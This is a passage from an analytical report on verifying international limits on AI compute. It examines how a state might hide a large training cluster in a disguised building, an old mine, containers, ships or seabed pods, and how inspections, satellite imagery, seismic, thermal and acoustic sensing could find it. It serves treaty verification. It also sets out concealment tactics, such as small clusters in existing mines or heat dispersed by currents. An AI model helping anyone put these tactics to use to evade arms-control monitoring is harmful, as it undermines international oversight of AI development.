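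Such a room could fit 10,000 H100e in 200 square meters, less than half a percent of one of the buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus, so a casual tour could easily miss it. Its plumbing would be harder to overlook. The 56 racks, at a little over 100 kW each, would give off about 6 MW of heat. Removing that heat with water that warms by 10 degrees requires a flow of about 0.14 cubic meters per second, which takes a supply pipe and a return pipe each about 30 centimeters across. An inspector with the drawings could trace every large pipe and cable. This is much easier before the walls are finished, which is a good reason to start visits during construction.

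The nuclear record suggests that these checks work where inspectors apply them. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's full safeguards. But the same system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Baker lists four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites, and the agency found none of these sites mainly through its ordinary procedures. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Design checks on AI data centers would probably also deter cheating at declared sites, but a state that still wanted to cheat would probably use a building whose plans it never had to submit.

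### A visit at short notice

Inspectors can check a disguised data center through a challenge inspection. Under agreements known as Additional Protocols, the IAEA can inspect nearly any location in a country, and its inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up particles of nuclear material. Chips leave no such residue, and a state with a few days' warning might be able to remove them all before inspectors arrived. Newer chips with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would fill about six trucks.

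For this reason, the amount of notice before an inspection matters more for AI than for nuclear material. Baker suggests that inspectors of AI sites arrive at short notice and search anything that leaves the site. A state could remove the racks faster than the pipes and heavy cables. If inspectors found 6 MW of water cooling in an empty hall, that wouldn't prove a violation, but it would be very hard to explain if the building were supposed to be a furniture warehouse.

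A state could also refuse the visit or claim that the hall contains military secrets. Past treaties have accommodated secrecy, as when START I let the host escort inspectors, control their travel and provide some of their equipment. Data center inspectors could accept quite tight restrictions, since they need only a brief look to tell whether a hall contains racks of servers. Baker and colleagues note that if the state still refuses, an agreement could define the refusal itself as a violation.

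They nevertheless treat these inspections as a supplement to other checks, because a well-hidden site with good security may never come under suspicion.

### A ban on deliberate concealment

The United States and the Soviet Union made some forms of hiding illegal in themselves. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) obliges each side "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The next sentence adds that the duty "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The companion agreement on offensive missiles has the same rule and the same exemption, as the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I* shows. (The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.)

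The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, was more specific. The agreed statements in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* define concealment as measures that a party takes deliberately to impede verification. They also forbid covering missile silos with shelters that impede verification by national technical means.

The 1972 rule was easy to apply to silos because they don't need shelters, but a data center needs a roof, which hides the chips even if no one intends to conceal them. Under the rule's wording, roofs would count as current construction practice, and indoor substations and Amazon's design without visible fans probably would too. A direct copy of the rule would ban dummy equipment, satellite jamming and nets over cooling units, but it wouldn't make the inside of any building easier to see.

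The SALT II definition is broader and would cover a cluster placed in a smelter to hide it from satellites, since that is plainly deliberate. But inspectors would have to prove that purpose, and by the time they had evidence from inside the smelter, they would also have found the undeclared chips, which are a violation in themselves.

The rule would be most useful against covers that monitors can see from outside. If an owner put a screen around a row of chillers, monitors could object to the screen without knowing what the chillers cooled. The owner might answer that the neighbors had complained about the noise, which is often true. The 1972 treaty sent such ambiguous cases to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, and an AI agreement would need something similar. It would also need a list of permitted covers, because data center design changes so quickly that "current practice"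 could mean something different every two years.

Another idea from SALT II may suit data centers better. Some aircraft that couldn't carry long-range cruise missiles had to look different from those that could, in a way related to their function. For data centers, the nearest equivalent is cooling capacity, because no large cluster can run without it. An agreement could require any large building with more than a set amount of cooling either to register or to keep its cooling units in plain view. Companies with indoor cooling equipment would then have to register or rebuild, a kind of demand that the 1972 exemption spared missile builders.

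## Can it be put underground?

Several companies already run data centers underground, including one in a Norwegian mine that uses 80 MW. Burial hides the building and the rooftop equipment that analysts would normally count. The site still needs a large power supply and somewhere to send its heat, and digging a new 100 MW site would bring up about a million tons of rock. A data center in an old mine is harder to detect because the digging ended long ago.

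### Mines and tunnels already in use

Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine on Norway's west coast, 700 meters inside a mountain and 60 meters below sea level. According to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), it opened in 2017, has a second level planned for 120 MW, and may add 200 MW on a third. An earlier Computer Weekly article, *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*, reported only 10 MW in operation. Twelve heat exchangers can transfer up to 90 MW of heat to water from the adjacent fjord, so the site has no cooling towers. Its chief commercial officer says it blends into the rock face so well that no neighbor has ever complained.

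The halls in the Lefdal mine can take 300 kW racks, about three times what a GB200 rack draws. The one AI system that BeBeez describes there, a Norwegian research computer called Olivia, has 304 Nvidia accelerators and uses 219 kW. Lefdal is good evidence that a mine can power and cool a large cluster, but not that anyone has trained a leading model in one.

Tencent's site in Guizhou, in southwest China, is mostly above ground. China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) puts its area at 470,000 square meters, with a little over 30,000 of that in five tunnels. The tunnels hold 50,000 of the site's 300,000 servers. At a typical 400 watts each, those 50,000 would draw about 20 MW. The hill is 100 meters high, the entrances are about 15 meters tall, and outside air should cool the tunnels for 70 percent of the year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans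 huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. Tencent replanted the hillside afterwards, but it also publicized the project on national television.

Other sites are smaller. Iron Mountain's data center in a Pennsylvania limestone mine has about 31,000 square meters and could reach 40 MW, according to Bisnow. Miller (2026) notes in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* that most underground data centers reuse caves, mines or military shelters because building underground is expensive.

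At 1.3 kW of IT power per chip, 80 MW would run about 60,000 H100s, six times the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* would allow. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, 13 times Lefdal's capacity. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily therefore holds for the largest sites but not for one of 100 MW.

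*Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes a company's unbuilt design for an underground data center of up to 1,000 MW on 30 acres, which the company says would use no grid electricity or city water. The company's selling points are lower noise and easier permits. If air carried away the heat, as at a surface site, the exhaust openings alone would cover about 17,000 square meters, a seventh of the plot, so the site wouldn't be secret.

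### What still has to reach the surface

Burying a data center hides most of what photographs would show, from the foundations to the chillers. An analyst who found the entrance still wouldn't know whether the site held 5,000 chips or 50,000.

An underground data center would still have to release its heat outside, because rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb it all. If the cavern walls were 20 degrees warmer than the rock behind them, each square meter would absorb only about 6 watts after a year, so 100 MW would need nearly 17 square kilometers of wall. Heat would also take decades to seep up through 100 meters of rock, so a thermal camera could find only the places where the cooling air or water comes out.

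Air is a poor way to cool a buried 100 MW site. The access road at Lefdal is 14 meters wide and 8.5 meters high, according to Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine*. A tunnel that size carries about 600 cubic meters of air a second at 5 meters a second. A 100 MW site needs 8,300, so it would take 14 such tunnels to bring the air in and 14 more to let it out. Water cooling would need 4.8 cubic meters a second, which fits in one supply pipe and one return pipe, each about 1.75 meters across. A large buried site would therefore have to be close to the sea, a big lake or a river, or else put cooling towers on the surface, which searchers can use to shorten their list of mines.

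An underground data center also needs a power supply. Lefdal added a connection to the regional 132-kilovolt network in 2023. Burying the cable hides it from cameras, but not necessarily from magnetic sensors. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) describes airborne sensors that could detect power lines up to 40 kilometers away, and to a depth of 100 meters. The report, by a group of scientists called JASON who advise the US government, is still one of the most detailed public accounts of the subject. Generators inside the mountain would remove the need for a power line but would require air, fuel and an outlet for very hot exhaust.

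Staff and deliveries pass through a few entrances, so they are easy to watch but harder to interpret. At Lefdal, trucks can drive all the way in, according to Data Center Map's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter*, so satellite images would show a truck entering the mountain but not its load.

### A million tons of rock

At the density of OpenAI's buildings in Abilene, a 100 MW data center needs about 30,000 square meters of floor. Lefdal's planned levels come to a similar figure. Suppose the halls are 8 meters high and the access road is like Lefdal's, 1,300 meters long:

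30,000 × 8 + 1,300 × 14 × 8.5 ≈ 395,000 cubic meters

Solid rock weighs about 2.7 tons per cubic meter and expands by roughly half when broken. The table assumes a two-year dig, 25-ton trucks and a heap 10 meters high. The 10 MW site has a smaller tunnel, 300 meters long, 6 meters wide and 6 meters high.

| Size of site | Rock removed | Weight | Truckloads a day | Area of the heap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
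| 10 MW | 35,000 m³ | 94,000 tons | 5 | 0.5 hectares |
| 100 MW | 395,000 m³ | 1.1 million tons | 58 | 6 hectares |
| 1,000 MW | 2.6 million m³ | 6.9 million tons | 378 | 38 hectares |

A 6-hectare heap would fill about 600 pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image, so anyone comparing pictures of the area would notice it, but it wouldn't look strange in a mining district. Digging 14 kilometers of ordinary metro tunnel, 6 meters across, produces as much rock, and a large open-pit copper mine can move that much in a few days. Lefdal has 120,000 square meters of floor under a 19-meter roof. If the roof is that high throughout, miners removed about 2.3 million cubic meters of rock to sell the olivine, nearly six times the volume a 100 MW data center would need.

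A project that brings up a million tons of plain granite and sells none of it needs an explanation. Mines and metro lines also involve heavy digging, but their ore shipments and stations show what it is for. The 10 MW dig is much harder to question, because five trucks a day could come from a quarry or a road tunnel.

A small dig may leave no visible heap. Harper reports that smugglers often start a border tunnel inside one building and finish it inside another, which keeps the dirt out of sight. Those tunnels are tiny compared with the space a large data center would need, and a warehouse could not hold a million tons of rock.

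### Finding a hollow space

Happer and colleagues compared the main ways of detecting and studying underground sites. The ranges below are theirs.

| Method | Where the sensor must be | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and radar images | Satellite or aircraft | Heaps, entrances, roads, power lines | Doesn't show what is inside |
| Radar measurement of ground movement | Satellite or aircraft | Ground sinking over a new tunnel | Needs shallow tunnels in soft ground |
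| Listening for vibration | Up to about 1 km | Running machines and their position | Needs sensors close to the site |
| Seismic imaging | About 100 m | Size and shape | Usually needs explosions or vibrating machines |
| Gravity | About 100 m | Missing rock | Natural variation in the rock |
| Low-frequency electromagnetic waves | Within about three tunnel widths | Hollow spaces | Groundwater, and sensors every few meters |

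Only the first two can be used to search a country without its permission. One of them is ground movement. Tunneling in soft ground removes slightly more soil than the tunnel occupies, and the ground above slowly sinks to fill the gap. Above a tunnel 4.25 meters wide and 13.4 meters deep in English clay, the surface had sunk 2.2 centimeters after 23 days and 8 centimeters after 504 days.

A radar satellite can measure this by photographing the same place twice from the same position and comparing the returning waves:

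Ground movement = fraction of a wave by which the echo has shifted × wavelength ÷ 2

The wavelength is divided by two because the wave travels down and back. At a wavelength of 5.6 centimeters, each full cycle means 2.8 centimeters of movement, so 8 centimeters of sinking would give almost three cycles. The ground keeps sinking for a year or more, so a satellite could still detect the movement if it began observing after the dig had started. Hard rock barely sinks, so the method could expose a shallow hall dug in clay but probably not a cavern like Lefdal.

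Vibration works the other way round and travels best through rock. For clear recordings at the highest useful frequencies, sensors have to be within 20 to 60 meters of a machine in soil, but 200 to 600 meters is close enough in rock. Happer and colleagues give a rough formula for how fast the ground shakes, before the rock absorbs some of the energy:

Speed ≈ 2.5 micrometers per second × (100 m ÷ distance) × √(watts of vibration entering the ground)

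If a cooling pump put one watt of vibration into the rock, the ground 500 meters away would move at about 0.5 micrometers per second. That's more than a hundred times the electronic noise of a geophone, the standard seismic sensor, in a one-hertz band. An array of geophones could therefore detect and locate the pumps, but it would be hard to tell from the signal whether they cooled computers or drained a mine. The clearest public recording is of a much louder source, a one-megawatt tunnel-boring machine 50 meters below the sensor.

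Lasers can measure vibration from farther away, but on bare ground they were at least 30 decibels noisier than geophones, and Happer and colleagues thought them impractical beyond a fraction of a kilometer. They work better on exposed metal. In one test, a laser picked up vibration from the exhaust stack of underground generators, so vents and transformers outside a mountain may reveal more than the ground above it.

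Gravity is weaker over a cavern because rock is missing:

Drop in gravity = G × missing mass ÷ distance²

Digging the halls for a 100 MW site would remove about 650,000 tons of rock. At 100 meters above the site, this would reduce gravity by less than half a millionth of its normal strength, which a good field instrument can measure. At a satellite's height of 500 kilometers, the effect would be 25 million times smaller and far too weak to detect, so gravity surveys are only useful for checking a particular hill from close range.

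Koopmanschap and Barten likewise call geophysical sensing in general "a confirmation tool, not a search tool" and warn that damping could make the vibrations undetectable. The JASON ranges are 27 years old and sensors have certainly improved, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures* describes current detection of secret underground structures as relying on "random tips and human intelligence". The laboratory was explaining why its own research project was necessary, so it had some reason to understate current capabilities, and intelligence agencies may have better methods that they don't publish.

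### When the hole is already there

Reusing a mine defeats most of these methods. The heap is decades old, the entrance is already mapped, and a gravity survey would find the hollow space described in the mining records. Any sinking of the ground stopped long ago or has an innocent cause. BeBeez reports that customers at Lefdal typically move in about 12 months after signing. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites a likelier way to cheat than underwater ones, mainly because technicians can reach the machines.

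At 100 MW, power and cooling are still the hardest things to hide. A new high-voltage connection to a disused mine would be unusual, as would a warm outflow from one. A working mine offers better cover because it already runs pumps, crushers and fans. However, few mines use 100 MW, and searchers could check whether power use matches output at those that do, as they could at a smelter.

At 10 MW these clues mostly disappear. The cluster would need about 830 cubic meters of air a second, which a large mine's ordinary ventilation can supply. Its electricity use would also be normal for a mine. If the owner brought in the racks a few truckloads at a time, satellites would probably never pick out the site.

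A military tunnel adds guards and a reason to refuse visitors. Happer and colleagues counted hundreds of underground installations worldwide in 1999, with many more under construction, so inspectors would have many innocent sites to rule out. Most would lack the power for a large cluster. An agreement could ask states to list their mines and tunnels with more than a few megawatts of supply, which would give inspectors a place to start. A mine with a single entrance road would also be easier to monitor than a warehouse, because the owner could only take the racks out by that road, and inspectors could watch it by satellite or from a parked car.

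### The military complex in Beijing

The best-known suspected case is a military complex under construction in southwest Beijing. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* cites Financial Times reporting that the high-security site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground work. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, thinks the complex will probably serve as a hardened command center.

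The AI data center is a further guess. Webster argues that the complex has enough space, that its military purpose would explain the secrecy, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He says he found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, though he is not a specialist. He adds that a government running a secret program would hide the evidence, which is true but would apply equally to any large building site in China.

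A doubtful comparison weakens the argument from size. Webster calls the Beijing complex far bigger than Meta's planned 92-acre campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres appears to be the floor area of Meta's buildings. Epoch AI measured 11 square kilometers of cleared land at the Louisiana site, nearly twice the size of the complex.

The lake might reveal a data center instead of hiding it. A water surface sheds very roughly 35 watts per square meter for each degree it warms, so a lake of one square kilometer would warm by about 3 degrees if it had to shed 100 MW of heat. Landsat could measure that, and in a Beijing winter an ordinary photograph might show open water where other lakes had frozen. A gigawatt would be far too much for such a lake. New substations able to carry hundreds of megawatts, or large water pipes leading to the lake, would be much better evidence than the area inside the fence.

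### Safe from bombs, or just harder to find?

States have built underground mostly to survive attack. Happer and colleagues trace the trend to the 1991 Gulf War, which showed that precision weapons could destroy almost any building on the surface. Miller reports that drone strikes on several Amazon data centers have revived cloud companies' interest in bunkers. Tens of meters of rock would protect the chips well, and that protection alone may justify building underground for a government that expects sabotage.

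Burial does less to protect the training run. Happer and colleagues call power lines an obvious target for disabling an underground site, and a cooling-water intake is just as exposed. An attacker who disabled either could stop the computers without reaching them, at least until the damage was repaired. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a temporary stop might be enough for a rival.

Burial does much less to prevent discovery of a 100 MW site if the state has to dig it from scratch, because the excavated rock, power line and cooling water are all visible during construction. It is better at hiding the site's purpose. Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Western intelligence agencies still learned of it before Iran declared it in 2009, although it needed far less electricity and cooling than a 100 MW data center. But satellite images would show almost no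 sign of a 10 MW cluster in an old mine, and it would most likely be found through one of the about 150 people who knew where it was.

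## Can it be put in containers, on ships or under the sea?

Containers make a cluster quicker to set up but do little to hide it, because the chillers, transformers and generators stand outside them. A ship can enclose that equipment too, although other governments can track ships. Satellites would probably not detect a working cluster on the seabed, but building one would be conspicuous and repairing it very hard, so a state with an old mine or a suitable factory would have little reason to try.

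### What fits in a container

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a 12-meter container that holds about 100 H100e and draws 100 kW. Their example is a 2018 product from the equipment maker Vertiv, with two to six cooling units inside and condensers outside. Similar packaged air conditioners serve 43 percent of American commercial buildings, so one such container would attract no attention.

Containers now hold far more. The Korean company LG CNS sells an "AI Box" that takes up to 576 accelerators and 1.2 MW of IT load, according to The Korea Times' *LG CNS unveils container-based AI Box for rapid AI data center expansion*. If the accelerators were Nvidia GB200s, they would fill eight racks and provide about 1,400 H100e. At Nvidia's figure of 120 kW per rack, they would draw 960 kW, which is within the box's limit.

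| | Older container | AI Box with GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 100 H100e | 1,400 H100e |
| IT power | 0.1 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Containers for 10,000 H100e | 100 | 7 |
| Containers for 100,000 H100e | 1,000 | 70 |

A container's chip count can be misleading. Scientific Computing World's *Runware packs 1MW of AI inference into a 20-foot container* describes a container with around 1,200 accelerators, or 0.83 kW each. That is well below the roughly 1.3 kW an H100 needs, so these are probably smaller chips. Runware sells the container for running finished models, not for training.

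The AI Box needs generators, battery rooms and chillers around it. LG CNS plans to put about 50 boxes on a 27,179-square-meter site in Busan, or one for every 540 square meters, while a standard 12-meter container covers about 30 square meters. At that density, seven boxes would need about 3,800 square meters of land, plus the same half-dozen chillers as a building of that capacity. A state could put the boxes inside a warehouse, but the chillers would still be outside, as with any converted warehouse.

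Commercial builders are also moving away from containers for large sites. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) explains that a shipping container fixes the layout and limits how densely the owner can pack equipment. Suppliers now prefer bigger prefabricated blocks that arrive in sections. The 1 MW version of one Vertiv block is about 26.5 meters long and 24 meters wide.

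### Could the containers move before inspectors arrive?

A loaded container can travel on an ordinary truck, so a state might try to move its cluster before an announced inspection. The rest of the site is much harder to move. Bontigui and colleagues point out that builders still have to grade the land and pour foundations on site. A single 500 kW power module weighs about 23 tons and has to be lifted by crane from six points.

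Restarting somewhere else would take time as well. Full testing of a new commercial site takes three to eight months because the grid connection, generators and batteries are first connected to each other there. A government in a hurry could skip some of the tests. Money Today (2026) reports that Korean companies can build modular data centers in as little as three months. If a cluster ran for three months and then spent three months moving, it would do half as much work as one that stayed in place. The move would also leave behind foundations, pipes and heavy cables that the owner would have to explain.

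Mobility might therefore help a state get through one inspection, but it would be a costly way to stay hidden for years. Small groups of containers that never moved would be harder to find. Scher and Thiergart think a site with 5,000 H100s, drawing about 6 MW, would probably be too small to detect by its power use. That estimate doesn't address whether many such sites could train one model together.

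### Barges and ships

Most floating data centers are still only planned, and most of those would stay in port. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro* reports that the Californian company Nautilus runs a 6.5 MW barge at the Port of Stockton. It also reports that the Japanese shipping company MOL and Karpowership, which operates floating power plants, plan a 73 MW floating data center for 2027. Singapore's Seatrium has a 30 MW concept with six 5 MW modules on a barge without an engine. Bureau Veritas' *Seatrium's Floating Data Center* (2026) announced approval in principle for the concept in July.

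The largest floating data center designs come from Samsung Heavy Industries, a Korean shipbuilder. In May, ABS (2026), which checks ship designs against safety rules, approved a 50 MW version in principle. This version has its own power generation so that it needs less electricity from shore. ABS gave a 200 MW design the same approval in August. Samsung has nearly finished the basic design of two 50 MW units for Texas, but on December 1 it still had no tenant or signed order, according to Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026).

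A group led by the shipping company NYK designed its floating data center concept for the quayside, where staff can walk aboard and power and telecommunications are close by. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) reports that access, communications and independent power remain significant problems farther offshore.

To a searcher, a data center on a barge at a quay is much like one on land, except that seawater can replace the chillers. A 50 MW barge would need about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second if the water warmed by 5 degrees. The warm water would come out near the surface, where a sharp thermal camera might detect it. The barge would also need either a heavy power cable from shore or its own engines, which would need fuel deliveries and give off hot exhaust.

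At sea, fuel would be the main difficulty. Diesel engines producing 50 MW burn roughly 300,000 liters (250 tons) a day, or about 23,000 tons over three months, which is a whole tanker's cargo. The largest container ships have engines more powerful than 50 MW, but it would be strange for a ship that stayed in one place and carried no cargo to use this much fuel.

Large commercial ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A ship can switch its transponder off, but radar satellites can still detect the hull. Teague and colleagues note that analysts already compare radar images with AIS signals to find ships that have stopped broadcasting, mainly to enforce sanctions and fishing rules. Analysts can identify a suspicious ship this way, but they can't tell what is inside it.

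A ship looks like much better cover for a 10 MW data center. The racks would take up perhaps 200 square meters below deck, and large cruise ships already generate several times that much electricity. A satellite image would show an ordinary ship. The crew would know about the computers, and powering them would burn around 50 tons of fuel a day even at anchor, but foreign analysts might never look into the fuel use. A challenge inspection would also be harder to arrange, because a suspect ship can leave before inspectors arrive and a warship is immune from boarding under international law. An agreement that covered only buildings would leave a serious gap by omitting ships.

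Drifting platforms are much less suitable for training. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) describes floats planned by the Scottish company Mocean Energy, each of which would supply about 500 kW from waves and sunlight and connect to land by satellite. Mocean's chief executive says they would "basically be invisible", though he was talking about the view from shore. Each float could power about 380 H100s, so 10,000 H100s would need about 26 floats. Satellite links would be far too slow for the traffic between chips in an ordinary training run. The trial unit generated about 10 kW, a fiftieth of the planned output.

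### What companies have put under the sea

In September 2026, Teague and colleagues published the most detailed assessment of underwater data centers as hiding places. An underwater data center is a set of steel capsules on the seabed, connected to shore by a cable that carries power and data. Some capsules are filled with dry nitrogen at normal air pressure and are cooled by seawater piped through heat exchangers. Others are filled with a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. The liquid carries heat from the chips to the capsule walls and stops the sea from crushing the capsule, so the walls can be thinner.

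Microsoft's Project Natick was the first real test of an undersea data center. In 2015 the company ran a single rack 11 meters underwater off California for four months, and cooling took only 3 percent of the power. From June 2018 to July 2020 it ran a larger capsule, with 864 servers drawing 240 kW, about 36 meters down off Orkney, Scotland. Fewer than 1 percent of those servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, perhaps because the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere prevented corrosion and no one was inside to bump the equipment. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. Observers widely blamed the difficulty of repairing and upgrading sealed machines, a concern the project's leader had earlier dismissed.

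The Chinese company Highlander is the only one operating underwater data centers commercially. It began tests off Hainan in 2021, installed its first commercial module there in 2023 and added another, with about 400 servers, in February 2025. It eventually wants 100 modules. Its newer site off Shanghai gets more than 95 percent of its power from an offshore wind farm. Ammon News' *World's first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (2026) gives the Shanghai site's capacity as 24 MW, but that is its planned full capacity. Teague and colleagues put its actual power in May 2026 at 2.3 MW, and they exclude the site from most of their analysis because it isn't completely underwater.

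Other announced projects have achieved less. Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that the American company Subsea Cloud was operating any of its pods. NetworkOcean, a startup that planned to lower a 0.5 MW capsule into San Francisco Bay for an hour, ran into trouble because it lacked permits. The public record contains no fully submerged cluster anywhere near the size of a leading AI data center, and the Natick cluster had no AI accelerators.

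### A hundred thousand H100e on the seabed

Teague and colleagues examine a cluster of 100,000 H100e drawing 150 to 200 MW. They assume 2 MW per pod, more than anyone has verifiably put underwater, which gives 75 to 100 pods. With 15 to 30 meters between the centers of neighboring pods, each takes up 225 to 900 square meters of seabed:

75 × 225 m² ≈ 1.7 hectares

100 × 900 m² = 9 hectares

If the pods could handle only 1 MW each, their number and the area would double.

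Supplying power looks feasible, since undersea cables already carry more than 1,000 MW. Cooling is easier than on land. Networking is harder, because even the smallest layout, if square, would be about 130 meters across, and the usual optical links reach only 50 meters. Teague and colleagues still think a determined state could build the network if it accepted the extra cost.

Keeping the network running would be the biggest obstacle. Technicians at AI data centers regularly unplug and reseat optical connectors or clean dust off fibers. Nitrogen protects chips from corrosion but doesn't prevent these optical faults, so Natick's low failure rate is a poor guide to how often a training cluster would fail. At the rates Meta has published for its training runs, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted roughly 29 to 80 times a day. Restarting would resolve some interruptions, but for many of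 the rest the operator would have to haul up a pod containing at least a thousand chips. Subsea Cloud claims it could retrieve one of its lighter pods in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale.

The operator could instead install spare chips and extra network links, then leave broken ones switched off. This would work better for shorter runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100e running at 40 percent of its rated speed would reach 10²⁵ operations, the most Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow, in about three days. It could exceed that limit before many machines failed.

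Reaching 10²⁷ operations would take about ten months. If the servers failed as often as IBM's do on land, 18 to 40 percent would be out of action by the end. A rich state could still finish by installing many more chips than it needed, but Teague and colleagues expect a severe delay.

### How much would the sea warm up?

The sea would carry away 200 MW without much trouble. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the water has to move to keep the surface from warming by more than 0.3 degrees:

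Current speed = heat per second ÷ (heat capacity × warming × width × depth)

200 million ÷ (4.0 million × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 meters per second

The formula assumes that a steady current passes over the pods and picks up all their heat. The terms are:

- **Heat per second:** 200 MW is 200 million joules a second, the high end of the cluster's power use.
- **Heat capacity:** A cubic meter of seawater absorbs about 4.0 million joules for each degree it warms.
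- **Warming:** Surface temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees even in the steadier ocean basins, so a change of up to 0.3 would be hard to notice.
- **Width:** The heat spreads across a band of water 100 meters wide, somewhat narrower than the most compact layout.
- **Depth:** The heat mixes through only 10 meters of water, because in summer a warm upper layer often floats on colder water without mixing much.

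Most of these assumptions favor the searcher. If the cluster were 300 meters wide, a current of 0.06 meters per second would be enough to hide it. Coastal currents are usually much faster than 0.17 meters per second, so Teague and colleagues conclude that thermal satellites would probably miss the cluster in most open coastal water.

That seems right for a single image, but averaging many images might reveal a smaller change. A patch that was always 0.2 degrees warmer than the water beside it would stand out as the random variation averaged out. Tides would make this harder by pushing the warm water in different directions. As far as the published work shows, nobody has tried averaging images this way.

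Calm water is much worse for hiding heat. In a lake or sheltered bay where the wind moves the water at only 0.005 meters per second, 150 MW from a cluster 300 meters wide would warm a 35-meter column of water by about 0.7 degrees. In summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, the rise would be about 2.4 degrees. Building and repair would be easiest in calm water, but the heat would also be most obvious there.

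A cluster of 10,000 H100e would be harder to detect by its heat. If it gave off 20 MW across a width of 45 meters, a current of about 0.04 meters per second would keep the water from warming by more than 0.3 degrees.

### Listening for the transformers

An underwater cluster would also make noise. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 cycles a second, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues start from the noise of similar transformers on land, convert it to the underwater equivalent, subtract what the hull blocks and add up the noise from 75 to 100 pods. They get 127 to 147 decibels, measured by the underwater standard at a distance of one meter. An offshore wind turbine produces about 156 decibels. Each 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in power, so the turbine radiates between 8 and 800 times as much sound as the whole cluster.

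To estimate how far away a microphone could pick up the hum, they assume that it must still be at least 75 decibels when it arrives. The sound can therefore lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way:

Loss in decibels = 15 × log₁₀(distance in meters)

This gives 3 to 60 kilometers. Sound fades faster over long distances in shallow water, so they settle on 5 to 20 kilometers.

Even that range is very uncertain. The estimate allows for a 15-decibel error in the source level, which by this formula changes the distance tenfold. It also uses background noise from a deep-water site, and coasts are generally noisier, so the true range could well be shorter.

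The US Navy's long-range listening network would be little help in finding an undersea data center. It depends on a layer of deep water, roughly 600 to 1,200 meters down at middle latitudes, that carries sound for hundreds of kilometers, while Highlander's pods off Hainan are only about 35 meters down. A searcher would probably have to place sensors inside the host's territorial sea, which extends 22 kilometers from the coast. Two floating microphones dropped from an aircraft could locate the source by comparing the directions the sound comes from, but one standard American model lasts only eight hours, and the host might notice the aircraft.

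Even then, the searcher wouldn't know the source of the hum, because ships' generators, oil platforms, wind farms and pumping stations all produce sound at the same frequencies. A source that never moved and matched no declared installation would be more suspicious, but confirming what it was would probably take sonar. A small underwater robot could use it to image 9 hectares of seabed in a modest number of passes, though an alert host would hear the robot approaching.

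Acoustic detection would work much better with the host's permission. Teague and colleagues suggest that the parties to an agreement let one another install seabed microphones or run regular robot surveys. A state that rejected these terms would attract suspicion, although it could be trying to protect its submarines.

### Shipyards and cable ships

A seabed cluster would be easiest to find during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pressure vessels. Satellite analysts already watch such yards to estimate how fast countries build warships, so they might notice 75 to 100 large steel pressure vessels being built.

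That bottleneck may be weaker than it looks. At 35 meters, the water pressure on a capsule is only about 3.5 atmospheres higher than at the surface, much lower than the pressure inside many industrial gas tanks. A liquid-filled pod needs even less strength. Factories that have never built a submarine could probably make either kind, and Teague and colleagues accept that mass production could erode the advantage this bottleneck gives monitors.

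The power cable is probably the better clue. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. Most belong to a few known companies, and they carry AIS transponders, so a monitor could follow nearly the whole fleet. A cable ship that switched off its transponder near an empty stretch of coast would be worth investigating. But ships also lay cables for wind farms, and a cable for a cluster might look the same from above. If the state finished the work before the agreement began, monitors would have only archived images and old ship tracks to check.

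Repairs would give monitors more chances to detect the cluster. Ships that kept returning to the same patch of sea to raise and lower heavy objects would be hard to explain, though the operator could avoid these visits by installing enough spares at the start. The cluster would also be easy to sabotage by cutting its cable. The 2022 attacks on the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed that saboteurs can destroy seabed equipment and leave investigators struggling to prove who did it.

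For a data center of 100,000 H100e, I therefore find it convincing that, as Teague and colleagues think, a state would more likely cheat on land, either underground or in an ordinary industrial building. At 10,000 H100e, the main argument against the seabed is that it has no clear advantage over an old mine, where a technician can reach a loose connector on foot.

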